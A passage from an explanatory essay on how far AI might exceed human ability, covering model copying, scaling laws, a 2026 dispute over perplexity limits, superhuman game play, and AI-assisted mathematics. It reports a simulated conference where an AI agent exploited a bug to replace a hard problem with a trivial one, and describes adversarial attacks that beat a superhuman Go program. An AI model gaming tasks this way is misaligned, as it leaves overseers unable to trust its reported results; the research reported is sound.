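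Companies already move models between data centres and onto newer chips, and anyone with a powerful enough computer can download and run an open-weight model. Genewein and colleagues think future systems might move while running, or spread across several kinds of hardware.

Programs are routinely copied. A popular chatbot runs as many copies at once, and each starts with everything the original learned in training. Identical twins share their genes, but each must learn to read. A new copy of a program needs only a computer to run on, while Sotala cited a cost of $216,000 to $252,000 to raise an American child to 18, and many people then need several more years of training before they can do skilled work.

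Genewein and colleagues write that improving computer chips at their historical rate now takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. If programs could do this research, they write, a company could run 20 times as many of them within hours by interrupting other computing jobs, or within weeks by installing new chips.

Copies also make it safer to experiment on a mind. Sotala imagined a program that changes thousands of copies of itself in different ways, tests them and keeps the best. Better software can bring large gains. On one production-planning problem, computers became 43 million times faster between 1988 and 2003. Better hardware accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for about 43,000. However, Sotala warned that progress would be slow if minds are hard to understand, or if intelligence is a collection of special tricks with no simple theory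 behind it.

### Sharing what each copy learns

Copies of a model can learn from different data and then combine the results. Each copy computes the weight changes that would fit its own data. The copies then average those changes and all apply the average, so each one also learns from the others' data.

In a model with 10 billion weights, one change to every weight, at 16 bits each, comes to 160 billion bits. A link that carries 100 billion bits a second can send them in 1.6 seconds. Speech carries about 39 bits a second by the measure that Zheng and Meister use, so a person would have to talk for 130 years to send as many. CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage* quotes Hinton's larger example, in which copies with a trillion connections exchange on the order of a trillion bits.

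These comparisons exaggerate the difference because they count every digit of the machine's message but only the meaningful part of the person's. A CD-quality recording of one voice takes about 700,000 bits a second. If all those bits counted, the speaker would need less than three days to match the machine's message, and the machine's lead would shrink from a factor of more than two billion to about 140,000. Nobody knows how many of the digits in a set of weight changes matter, so the true ratio could be even smaller. The University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture* page summarises a 2025 talk in which Hinton put the advantage at "millions of times", which is a plausible order-of-magnitude estimate rather than a measurement.

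Developers already use this kind of sharing during training, when many chips process different batches of data and pool their results. It is much less common afterwards, because the copies that people use generally have fixed weights. What one copy works out in a conversation doesn't reach the others unless it writes notes for them, as a person would. Genewein and colleagues also caution that records of another agent's actions may not be enough to learn from, because they can leave out what caused those actions.

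### Energy, bottlenecks and shared mistakes

Hinton pointed out that digital computers need precise manufacturing and a lot of energy to behave identically, as exact copying requires. Analogue hardware could use far less power by exploiting its own quirks, as brains may do, but its knowledge would be lost when the hardware failed. He also thought that no known learning method for analogue hardware scales as well as backpropagation, the standard method for training digital networks, which works out how to change each weight by tracing errors back through the network. Digital machines can offset analogue hardware's energy advantage by drawing more power.

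A more surprising objection is that people's slow communication is an advantage. Genewein and colleagues describe an argument by the machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence, who compares how fast a system computes with how fast it can communicate. If the brain performs 10¹⁵ operations a second and communicates 10 bits a second, it performs 10¹⁴ operations for every bit. A B200 chip with a link of 100 billion bits a second performs about 22,000. Lawrence argues that people have to build deep models of the world and of one another because they can communicate so little, and that machines that can exchange everything may never need such models.

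Models trained on human writing seem able to reason with human abstractions, but that doesn't show they would have developed them on their own. Genewein and colleagues doubt that a modern model trained only on knowledge from before Newton could have arrived at general relativity. In October 2026 an OpenAI system refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how hard certain logic problems are, but people had already framed the question. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow discussed the machine-checked proof in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Lawrence's argument is weaker in one respect, because designers can give a machine a narrow channel if that turns out to help, while people have no way to widen theirs.

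Copies also share their mistakes. If 11 people each have a 70% chance of answering a question correctly and their errors are independent, a majority vote is right about 92% of the time. Eleven copies that always give the same answer are still right only 70% of the time. Real copies vary more, because they can have different instructions and some randomness in their answers, but Genewein and colleagues consider it an open question how much similar copies gain from working together. They also describe a simulated mathematics conference in which one AI agent found a bug that let it replace a hard problem with a trivial one. The trick spread quickly through the group, although some agents objected and tried to alert the organisers.

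Developers could train copies differently so that they make different mistakes, but averaging weight changes works best when the copies are identical. To benefit from disagreement, a group of machines may therefore have to give up some of its ability to share learning.

### How much ability the advantages buy

Most of the six advantages make minds faster or more numerous, but not necessarily deeper. *Superintelligence 5* notes that it is not obvious how to multiply the quality of intelligence by a particular factor, or how speed relates to a measure such as IQ. Companies and governments already combine far more knowledge and labour than any person has, but the guide observes that they often move more slowly than their members.

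Comparing the designs of machines and brains can show that a machine has a thousand times the memory or a million times the bandwidth of a person, but not how many more proofs it would find or diseases it would cure. To find that out, researchers have to run experiments in which they give a system more computation and measure what else it can do.

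## What training experiments show about adding computation

Researchers usually run such experiments on language models, because text is plentiful and a single number can measure how well a model predicts it. They give the model a passage that was not in its training data and record the probability it assigns to each token that comes next, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. The model's loss is the average of −ln(p) over all the tokens, where p is that probability. A model that always gave the correct token a 50% chance would have a loss of 0.69, and at 25% the loss would be 1.39.

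In a scaling experiment, researchers train many models of different sizes, plot each one's loss against the computation used to train it, and fit a curve through the best results. The resulting formula, called a scaling law, lets them predict a larger model's loss before paying to train it.

### The first curves and their correction

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, or weights, on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens of web text. Loss fell smoothly with model size N, with the number of training tokens D and with computation C, as long as the other two were not in short supply:

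L(N) = (8.8 × 10¹³ ÷ N)^0.076

L(D) = (5.4 × 10¹³ ÷ D)^0.095

L(C) = (3.1 × 10⁸ ÷ C)^0.050

C is measured in petaflop-days, each of which is 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs. Under the third formula, ten times the computation cuts the loss by about 11%, since 10^−0.05 is about 0.89. Halving the loss takes about a million (2²⁰) times the computation. The shape of the network mattered much less than its size. Changing the ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 changed the loss by only a few percent.

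The 2020 study was less accurate about how to divide computation between a bigger model and more text. Training takes about 6 × N × D FLOPs, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens of text, so for a fixed amount of computation, a bigger model must train on less text. Kaplan and colleagues recommended using ten times the computation to train a model 5.5 times as large on only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues trained more than 400 models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) and concluded that both should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each.

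Hoffmann and colleagues traced part of their disagreement with Kaplan and colleagues to the learning rate, which sets how much the weights change at each step. Developers lower it towards the end of training because this improves the result. Kaplan's team had used the same schedule for every run, so the losses they measured partway through were higher than they would have been if the schedule had been set to end there. Most of the models Kaplan's team trained were also very small.

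To test their conclusion, Hoffmann and colleagues trained a model, Chinchilla, with the same amount of computation as an earlier model, Gopher. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, while Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla did better across a wide range of tests, and its ratio of 20 training tokens to each parameter became a rule of thumb.

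Hoffmann and colleagues also fitted a formula with a floor:

L(N, D) = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

E is the floor, the loss that would remain even for an ideal predictor, since writers can continue a sentence in many ways. The other terms are the loss added by having a finite model and a finite amount of text. Recent work confirms that including the floor greatly changes the fitted scaling law. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) surveyed published scaling laws and found that nearly all without a floor have an exponent of about 0.05 for computation. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) found that leaving out the floor gives a much worse fit and exponents that are far too low.

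In Hoffmann and colleagues' fit, the floor E is 1.69, α is 0.34 and β is 0.28. The part of the loss above the floor therefore falls as computation to the power −0.15, so ten times the computation removes about 30% of that part, and halving it takes about 90 times. But Chinchilla's loss under the formula is 1.94, only 0.25 above the floor, so ten times the computation would lower the total loss by just 4%. A million times the computation would lower it to about 1.72. Under the 2020 formula, the same increase would halve the total loss to 0.97, which is impossible if the floor is real.

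A model that reached a floor of this kind would predict everything predictable in human writing, including the next line of a proof that took its author years, so the floor doesn't limit models to roughly human ability. People are poor at predicting text, and Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found in 2022 that even fairly small language models do it better.

### Why a small fall in loss can bring a large gain

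By the same formula, Gopher's loss was 1.99, so Chinchilla's was less than 3% lower. Yet Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in dozens of subjects, which was more than seven points better than Gopher. (*Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, found problems with the fit, but its corrected constants make the difference in loss even smaller.)

Loss is an average over every token, and most tokens are easy to predict. If one token in a hundred depends on following an argument, and a better model raises the probability it gives to those tokens from 10% to 90%, the average loss falls by ln(9) ÷ 100, or 0.022, which is about 1% of Chinchilla's total loss. That drop would be hard to notice on a loss curve, even though the model would have gone from usually failing to follow the argument to usually following it.

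Small improvements in accuracy per step also make a large difference on long tasks. If a single error ruins the result, a model that gets each step right 98% of the time completes a 100-step task only 13% of the time. At 99.5% accuracy per step, it completes the task 61% of the time.

These examples show how a small fall in loss could matter, but lower loss doesn't guarantee any particular ability. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves that a model can have a very low loss on a sequence it predicts incorrectly, and shows that the more accurate of two models can have the higher loss if it is too confident. Scaling laws therefore forecast how well a model will predict text, but researchers have to test the model to find out what else it can do.

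### Training by trial and error

In the first stage of training, pretraining, a model learns to predict text. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts problems, a program or another model grades the attempts, and training makes the successful approaches more likely.

*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) describes experiments that took more than 400,000 hours of computing on graphics chips. The share of new problems that the models solved followed an S-curve:

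R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) ÷ (1 + (C_mid ÷ C)^B)

R₀ is the score at the start, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the amount of computation that gives the model half of its possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. Suppose a model starts at 20%, has a ceiling of 60% and a B of 1. It would score 40% at C_mid, 56% with ten times as much computation and 59.6% with a hundred times as much. In the experiments, the best training method had a fitted ceiling of about 61% on a model with 8 billion parameters.

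Other training methods plateaued at different levels, so a plateau can come from the method rather than a limit on machines. The problems were also similar to those the models had trained on, so the curve doesn't show how much they improved at anything else.

The runs may not have been approaching a ceiling. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compared the S-curve with a formula in which every tenfold increase in computation adds the same number of points, with no upper limit. Both fitted the measured runs almost perfectly, because flattening usually appears only late in training, at a cost most researchers can't afford. Forecasts up to twice the measured computation were very reliable in mathematics and less reliable in coding and planning. Much less is known about the effect of adding computation to reinforcement learning than to pretraining, where the curves cover increases of many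 millions of times.

### Longer reasoning

A trained model can also use more computation on each question by writing out a long chain of reasoning or making many attempts. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored about 76% on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles that people find easy, and about 88% when it used 172 times as much computation.

Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* explains why graphs of such results can mislead. Companies usually plot the score against computation on a logarithmic axis, where each equal step to the right means ten times as much computation. A straight line on that graph looks like steady progress, but each further gain of the same size takes ten times as much computation as the last. Over a wide enough range, the line also bends into an S-shaped curve.

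Brute force can produce the same kind of line. If a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is:

1 − 0.99^k

If a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once is about 10% in 10 attempts, 63% in 100 and nearly 100% in 1,000. Averaged over problems of varying difficulty, the gains from repeated attempts can look much like the gains from longer reasoning. Forethought's article guesses that o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, does better than this brute-force approach, but the data OpenAI released don't show by how much.

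The difference matters for whether machines can have deeper insights than people or just work faster. Repeated attempts help only when each has more than a negligible chance of success and someone can recognise a correct answer. Reinforcement learning and better pretraining can raise that chance, so reasoning time helps a model more when it has already learned more.

### The dispute over perplexity

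Because there are three ways to turn computation into ability, no single curve measures progress well. This became a practical problem in November 2026, when OpenAI's chief scientist proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that AI companies use perplexity to set shared limits on their models. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A model with a loss of 0.69 has a perplexity of 2, meaning it is as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

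Pachocki also published OpenAI's own losses, which fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to under 0.8 for the newest models (reported in Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). In his essay, Pachocki puts GPT-4 at about 0.91, says that a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking mathematics, and expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68 (reported in overfeed.news, 2026, *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post*). These losses are not comparable with Chinchilla's 1.94 because OpenAI used different test text from Hoffmann and colleagues. A week later, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called perplexity their "closest approximation of model IQ" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

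OpenAI's own graph is a reason to doubt that description. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noted that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses though they were almost three years apart. He concluded that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came after pretraining, and that pretraining began to improve quickly again with GPT-5.3. The philosopher Toby Ord suspected that the way OpenAI measured the curve might explain its shape. Mowshowitz thought this unlikely, but OpenAI acknowledges that it had little test text.

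Anthropic's reply came from Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, who had co-led the 2020 scaling study. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) called loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But loss doesn't account for reinforcement learning. The Chinese news report *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网, 2026) gives Kaplan's figures, which use Anthropic's internal score for overall capability. GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137, compared with 149 for o3. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

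Kaplan also argued that companies could make a model's loss worse without making the model weaker. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never outputs the letter Z, which has infinite perplexity but could still be very capable. Kaplan's remaining worry was that a limit would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce unintended behaviour. He would track the finished model's overall capability as well. Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve too. In *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, Faisal (2026) points out that only the shapes of the two curves are comparable, because each company uses its own text and units.

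Ivanov compared 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026 to estimate how much of their improvement was not reflected in perplexity. Among models with the same perplexity, capability rose by 6.9 points a year, versus 13.3 for the best open-weight models overall. About half of the improvement (52%, with a range of 35% to 75%) therefore came from something other than better text prediction. Ivanov was unsure whether the same is true of the leading companies' closed models. If it is, Pachocki is right that pretraining matters a great deal, but a curve showing only pretraining would badly underestimate how much capability models can gain from extra computation.

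### Diminishing returns

With all three methods, each improvement takes more computation than the last, as critics of scaling often point out. Laughlin expected diminishing returns from larger brains too. But the wiring models suggest that a primate brain would stop improving at two or three times its present size, whereas engineers can add computers until they run out of money, electricity or chips. With the 2020 exponent, doubling the computation cuts the loss by only about 3%, so a machine limited to one doubling would gain little. In Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, a million-fold increase would remove nearly 90% of the avoidable loss.

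Diminishing returns in loss may not mean diminishing returns in ability. In OpenAI's figures, the fall in loss from 0.91 to about 0.76 took models from GPT-4's level to original mathematics, and there is no agreed way to tell whether that was a bigger step than the one before it. Genewein and colleagues think that exponential growth in effective compute could bring anything from linear to exponential growth in ability. If the growth in ability is only linear, machines would improve steadily while compute kept multiplying, but their improvement would slow sharply once compute stopped multiplying.

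Better methods can also substitute for computation. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ FLOPs to train, and many took far fewer, according to 凤凰网. Some of them were among the most capable models in the world at the time.

### Running out of human text

Under Chinchilla's rule, larger models need more text, so text could become a bottleneck. In 2024, Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI estimated that people have produced about 300 trillion tokens of usable public text. At 20 tokens per parameter, that could train a model with 15 trillion parameters. Training it would take 6 × N × D, or about 2.7 × 10²⁸ FLOPs, 270 times the 10²⁶ that most of the 2026 Claude models stayed under. Text would run out at that point, before the formula came close to its floor.

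Developers can go further by reusing text. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that training on the same text up to four times helped almost as much as using fresh text. Four passes would provide four times the tokens, enough for a model four times as large, and training it would take 16 times the computation. *Unifying Data, Memory, and Compute Efficiency in LLM training* (2026) reports that the benefit shrinks as the text becomes less varied. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) offers a way to calculate the benefit by converting reused text into the amount of fresh text that would have had the same effect. After this conversion, the results fit the usual scaling curve, which suggests that a shortage of text slows progress gradually rather than halting it suddenly.

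Genewein and colleagues think models may get past the shortage of human text by learning from their own attempts at tasks, in simulations and in the real world. Reinforcement learning already works this way, and it depends more on problems and grades than on human writing. It works best where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics and coding. History and law have no such checker, so a lack of human text may limit models more in those fields.

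### Why children need so much less language

A child hears fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13. The language model Chinchilla was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or about a trillion words, which is 10,000 times as many. Some critics conclude that language models learn fundamentally worse than people do, and that adding computation will not fix this.

The BabyLM Challenge is a yearly competition to train language models on about as much language as a child encounters. Entrants can use at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a stricter category, and the organisers test the models' grammar and understanding. In the first competition, in 2023, the winning models outscored some models trained on trillions of words. This shows that models can learn the rules of a language from far fewer than a trillion words, although the tests cover much less than an adult's knowledge and reasoning.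 In 2024 the organisers found that entries that used more computation on the same small amount of text generally scored higher, so in 2025 they limited entrants to ten passes over the text.

That result suggests one reason why children need so few words. At 10¹⁵ FLOPs a second, Carlsmith's figure for the brain, a 13-year-old's brain has done about 4 × 10²³ FLOPs, close to the roughly 6 × 10²³ used to train Chinchilla. The child therefore had thousands of times as much computation per word as Chinchilla, though much of it went on seeing and moving. Even at the low end of Carlsmith's range, the child would have had many times more.

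Children also learn from what they see and touch, and they start with a brain shaped by evolution. The human genome can hold only about 750 megabytes, so it can't store much knowledge of the world, but it could easily specify a better way of learning. If it does, engineers could improve machines by copying it. Children's efficiency is evidence that today's training methods are far from the best possible, and an engineer who found a better one could use it with much more computation than a brain has. Until then, people keep an advantage in subjects where examples are scarce.

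### Beyond the measured range

The power law fits well within the range that researchers have measured. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, its average squared error was about 24 times smaller than that of the best exponential curve, which would level off sooner. But these curves are empirical fits, and one that matches every existing model can still fail for the next. Genewein and colleagues cite cases in which simple scaling laws broke down.

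In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues found that their formula for computation eventually predicted a lower loss than their formula for text allowed, so at least one formula had to fail. They estimated that this would happen at around 10,000 petaflop-days, give or take a factor of ten, and suggested that language models might reach their best possible performance near that point. Training Chinchilla two years later took about two-thirds of that amount. Developers have since used far more, and loss has kept falling, partly because they train on much more text than the 2020 study recommended.

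## How far machines have passed human performance

Scaling curves show ability rising with computation, but they don't mark the human level, so they don't show whether machines slow down after reaching it. If people were close to the best any mind could do, machines that caught up with them should level off soon afterwards. Games are the best place to look for this, because programs overtook the best players years ago and have kept improving, and ratings measure the gap.

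### Chess and Go

Chess players have Elo ratings, which predict results from the difference in rating, d, between two opponents:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−d ÷ 400))

A win counts as 1 point and a draw as half a point. A player rated 200 points above an opponent should average 0.76 points a game, and a player rated 400 points above should average 0.91.

In May 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ points to 2½. The highest human rating has risen only slightly since, from Kasparov's 2,851 in 1999 to Magnus Carlsen's 2,882 in 2014. The program Stockfish is now above 3,600 on engine rating lists, so Carlsen at his peak could expect less than 2% of the points against it. The exact gap is uncertain because engine ratings come from games between programs, and strong players rarely play enough serious games against engines to link the two scales.

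Faster chips explain only part of the improvement in computer chess. Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second. In 2009 Pocket Fritz 4, running on a mobile phone, examined fewer than 20,000 a second and scored 9½ out of 10 at a tournament in Buenos Aires, a performance rating of about 2,900.

The best engines now draw so often that tournament organisers start them from lopsided positions to get decisive games. Chess may limit how strong a player can become, since perfect play by both sides probably leads to a draw. If engines are near that limit, it is hundreds of rating points above the best human player.

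DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero started with only the rules of Go, whereas Deep Blue's programmers had grandmasters to advise them. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes how AlphaGo Zero learned. A neural network takes a position and gives a probability for each possible move, along with an estimate of who will win. A search uses this output to explore 1,600 continuations and usually finds a better move than the network's first choice. The program plays against itself using this search, and training then adjusts the network to match the search's moves and predict who won. The next search uses the improved network and finds even better moves.

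| Version | Learned from human games | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan (2015) | Yes | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee (2016) | Yes | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master (2017) | Yes | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero (2017), after 40 days | No | 5,185 |

AlphaGo Lee beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, by four games to one. Against AlphaGo Zero, it would win about one game in 4,000, based on their ratings. Silver and colleagues also trained a similar network on records of human games. It predicted human moves better than AlphaGo Zero's self-taught network but played worse.

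People then learned from the machines. In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) used a Go program to grade 5.8 million moves that professionals had played since 1950. The quality of the players' decisions barely changed for decades and then rose after AlphaGo appeared. Professional play had therefore levelled off well below the limit of human brains.

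### How amateurs beat a superhuman program

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained an attacking program to find weaknesses in KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. The attacker won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, even though human amateurs could beat the attacker. It lured KataGo into building a ring of stones, then surrounded and captured the ring, and KataGo reacted too late to save it. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, studied the method and won 14 of 15 games against a superhuman program without a computer's help during play.

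In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tried three ways to defend KataGo: adding hand-built examples of the trap to its training, training it against a succession of new attackers, and replacing its network with a different design. Each gave some protection against the known attack, but freshly trained attackers still won 91%, 81% and 78% of their games respectively, mostly with new versions of the same trap.

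A rating measures play against ordinary opponents, and strong players seldom build such rings, so a program can be far better than any person on average and still have a weakness that an amateur can exploit. The results in the table remain valid, because no professional had found the trap in years of playing these programs, but the attacks show that "superhuman" describes only their play in typical games.

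### Questions written by experts

Humanity's Last Exam is a much broader test than any game. Specialists wrote its 2,500 questions, which cover dozens of subjects from ancient languages to particle physics. When Phan and colleagues introduced the test in *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), the best model scored 8%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 74.2% for its model Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

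Part of that rise comes from how the test works. The organisers had kept only questions that leading models of the time got wrong, so the first scores had to be low. Claude Fable 5.2 could also use tools, which the models of early 2025 could not. Some of the official answers are also wrong. In 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse found that published evidence contradicted about 29% of those in chemistry and biology. Still, most of the gain is probably real. The organisers have since released a refined set of 1,000 questions, and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68% on it, according to Artificial Analysis in *Announcing Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5* (October 2026).

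One person would surely do badly on the whole exam, though nobody knows how badly, since a scholar of ancient languages can't usually answer questions about particle physics. Together, the question writers could answer nearly all of it. By this measure, models are well ahead of any individual in breadth of expert knowledge, but still behind a large enough group of specialists.

### Research mathematics

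An unsolved problem sets a higher standard than an exam, because everyone who has worked on it has failed. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) dates the main steps in machines' very fast progress toward this standard. In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. In February 2026, the best systems proved about half of ten small results from mathematicians' current research. By November, these systems were helping to settle some of the most famous questions in mathematics.

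Many of these proofs are written in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. Lean checks whether each step follows from the definitions, assumptions and earlier results (Yates, 2026, *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*). A long proof can therefore be shown to be correct beyond reasonable doubt before anyone has read it, provided the formal statement means what people think it means.

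That proviso mattered for quantum Yang–Mills theory. This type of theory dates to a 1954 paper by Yang and Mills (4 gravitons, *Yang-Mills Exists*, 2026). Physicists use one such theory to describe the strong nuclear force, but nobody had proved that the quantum version is mathematically well defined in four dimensions (three of space and one of time) until an OpenAI system did so in October 2026. The proof solves half of one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. The other half, which concerns the lightest particles the theory allows, remains open. An expert committee examined the work and found the formal theorem "initially a bit too weak" to establish that the theory was Yang–Mills (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, 2026). The committee devised stronger tests, which OpenAI's construction passed. It also found that OpenAI had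 not properly credited the earlier human work that the proof relies on.

**The invariant subspace problem.** When a globe spins, its axis stays still and the plane through its equator turns within itself. The axis and the plane are called invariant subspaces of the rotation. Finding such subspaces lets you break a complicated transformation into simpler parts. Every linear transformation of a finite-dimensional space with complex coordinates has an invariant subspace. The problem is whether this also holds in Hilbert space, the most important infinite-dimensional case, where each point has infinitely many coordinates whose squares add up to a finite total.

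Mathematicians had answered parts of the invariant subspace problem. *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, 2026) recounts that they proved in 1954 that the answer is yes for one well-behaved class of transformations, and that a 1973 theorem extended this to many more. In the 1980s Per Enflo and Charles Read found counterexamples in more general spaces, but the question remained open for Hilbert space. In 2013 Carl Cowen and Eva Gallardo announced a proof that the answer there was yes, then withdrew it because it had a gap.

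An internal version of Claude found on 14 November 2026 that the answer is no. Its five-page proof, which Anthropic released on 2 December, starts with transformations of finite-dimensional spaces that send every point to zero after enough repetitions. The proof joins larger and larger ones together, takes the limit, and shows that assuming the resulting transformation has an invariant subspace leads to a contradiction. Claude adapted the construction from an October result by OpenAI that had settled a weaker version of the question. It linked copies of the same block through small disturbances, instead of keeping the blocks separate as OpenAI had.

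The Lean version differs from the paper in small ways, such as the kind of limit it uses. Go Check Yourself rebuilt the Lean version, ran it through three separate checkers, and confirmed that the formal statement concerns Hilbert space (*GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem*, 2026). Two human preprints from 2023, one of them by Enflo, had claimed the opposite answer.

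Prime numbers become rarer as numbers get larger, and a standard formula predicts roughly how many there are below any given number. There are 455,052,511 primes below ten billion, and the formula is off by about 3,100. The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, would limit how large this error can get. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) states the hypothesis as the claim that all the non-trivial zeros of a function that encodes the primes lie on a single line. If that is true, the error at ten billion can't exceed about 92,000, and the limit grows only slightly faster than the square root of the number.

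On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found by working with Claude. The proof is 17 million lines long, which is probably more Lean than people have ever written, according to Williams (2026) in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it a day later in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), after volunteers confirmed that the formal statement correctly expressed the hypothesis, that the code compiled and proved that exact statement, and that several independently written checkers accepted every step.

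Alpöge and Claude worked together on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge steered the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and credited Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026) identifies Claude's contribution as the length of a chain used in the proof. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio, cited in Torres's *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (2026), said that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. The proof is therefore strong evidence of what an expert and a machine can do together. The invariant subspace proof is better evidence of what a machine can do with less help, since Anthropic's researchers mainly checked it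 and improved the writing.

Outsiders had little warning of the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Three months earlier, in August 2026, Claude had tried to prove it and failed, although, as Anthropic reported, the attempt produced a new result on a related problem by extending several mathematicians' ideas. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* fairly observed at the time that the hypothesis itself was no closer to a solution.

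These results don't clearly support Rees's suggestion that machines may have insights as far beyond us as string theory is beyond a mouse, because people who failed to find the proofs may still be able to understand them. According to Torres, the Riemann proof ran to more than 250,000 pages when written out in ordinary mathematical prose, which would take about 23 years to read at 30 pages a day. But a proof can be that long without containing any step that a person couldn't follow, and mathematicians expect to extract its main ideas. The invariant subspace proof is short, and the mathematician Cătălin Badea had published a walkthrough within days.

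### Hurricanes and persuasion

Mathematical results can be checked exactly, and hurricane forecasts can be checked against the storm's actual path. AFP's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (November 2026) reports that Google DeepMind's model makes three-day hurricane forecasts that are, on average, as accurate as earlier models' two-day forecasts. In weather forecasting, an improvement of one day has historically taken about a decade.

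A fairer comparison with people comes from the US National Hurricane Center, whose forecasters consult many models before issuing a forecast. Michael Lowry reports in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (September 2026) that DeepMind's model predicted storms' paths better than the center's official forecasts, by up to 30% at five days, and predicted their strength about as well. His figures cover the 2026 season only up to 6 September, and a few unusual storms could change them.

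In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI systems were more persuasive than debate champions. The systems were also nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Donations are better evidence of persuasion than survey answers because donors give up money.

The advantage may come more from speed than from a deeper understanding of people. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025), which reported earlier experiments with nearly 77,000 participants, found that models persuaded mostly by packing their messages with factual claims. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. A canvasser can't recall dozens of relevant facts in a few seconds, so a machine could be more persuasive without understanding people any better.

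### Whether human training data sets a limit

*Yes, Claude can do Nine Loops* (von Hippel, 2026) describes how Claude completed, within a month, a calculation that had seemed out of reach because of the amount of work it needed. Matt von Hippel, a physicist and science writer, had heard well-informed people say confidently that language models were close to a ceiling. Before making up his mind, he challenged AI companies to do the calculation, which came from his former field. The result makes it hard to maintain the strongest versions of the doubt that models that learn mainly from human writing can go far beyond it. However, the calculation used known methods, so it doesn't show that the models can produce new ideas.

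A model trained to imitate people can outperform them. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained a model on chess games between players rated no higher than 1,000, and it played at about 1,500. Weak players make different mistakes, so a program that always picks the move it predicts is most likely avoids many of them, much as a majority vote cancels individual errors. However, a model trained on players rated up to 1,500 did not surpass them, probably because their games were less varied. Voting also cannot produce a good move that none of the voters would consider.

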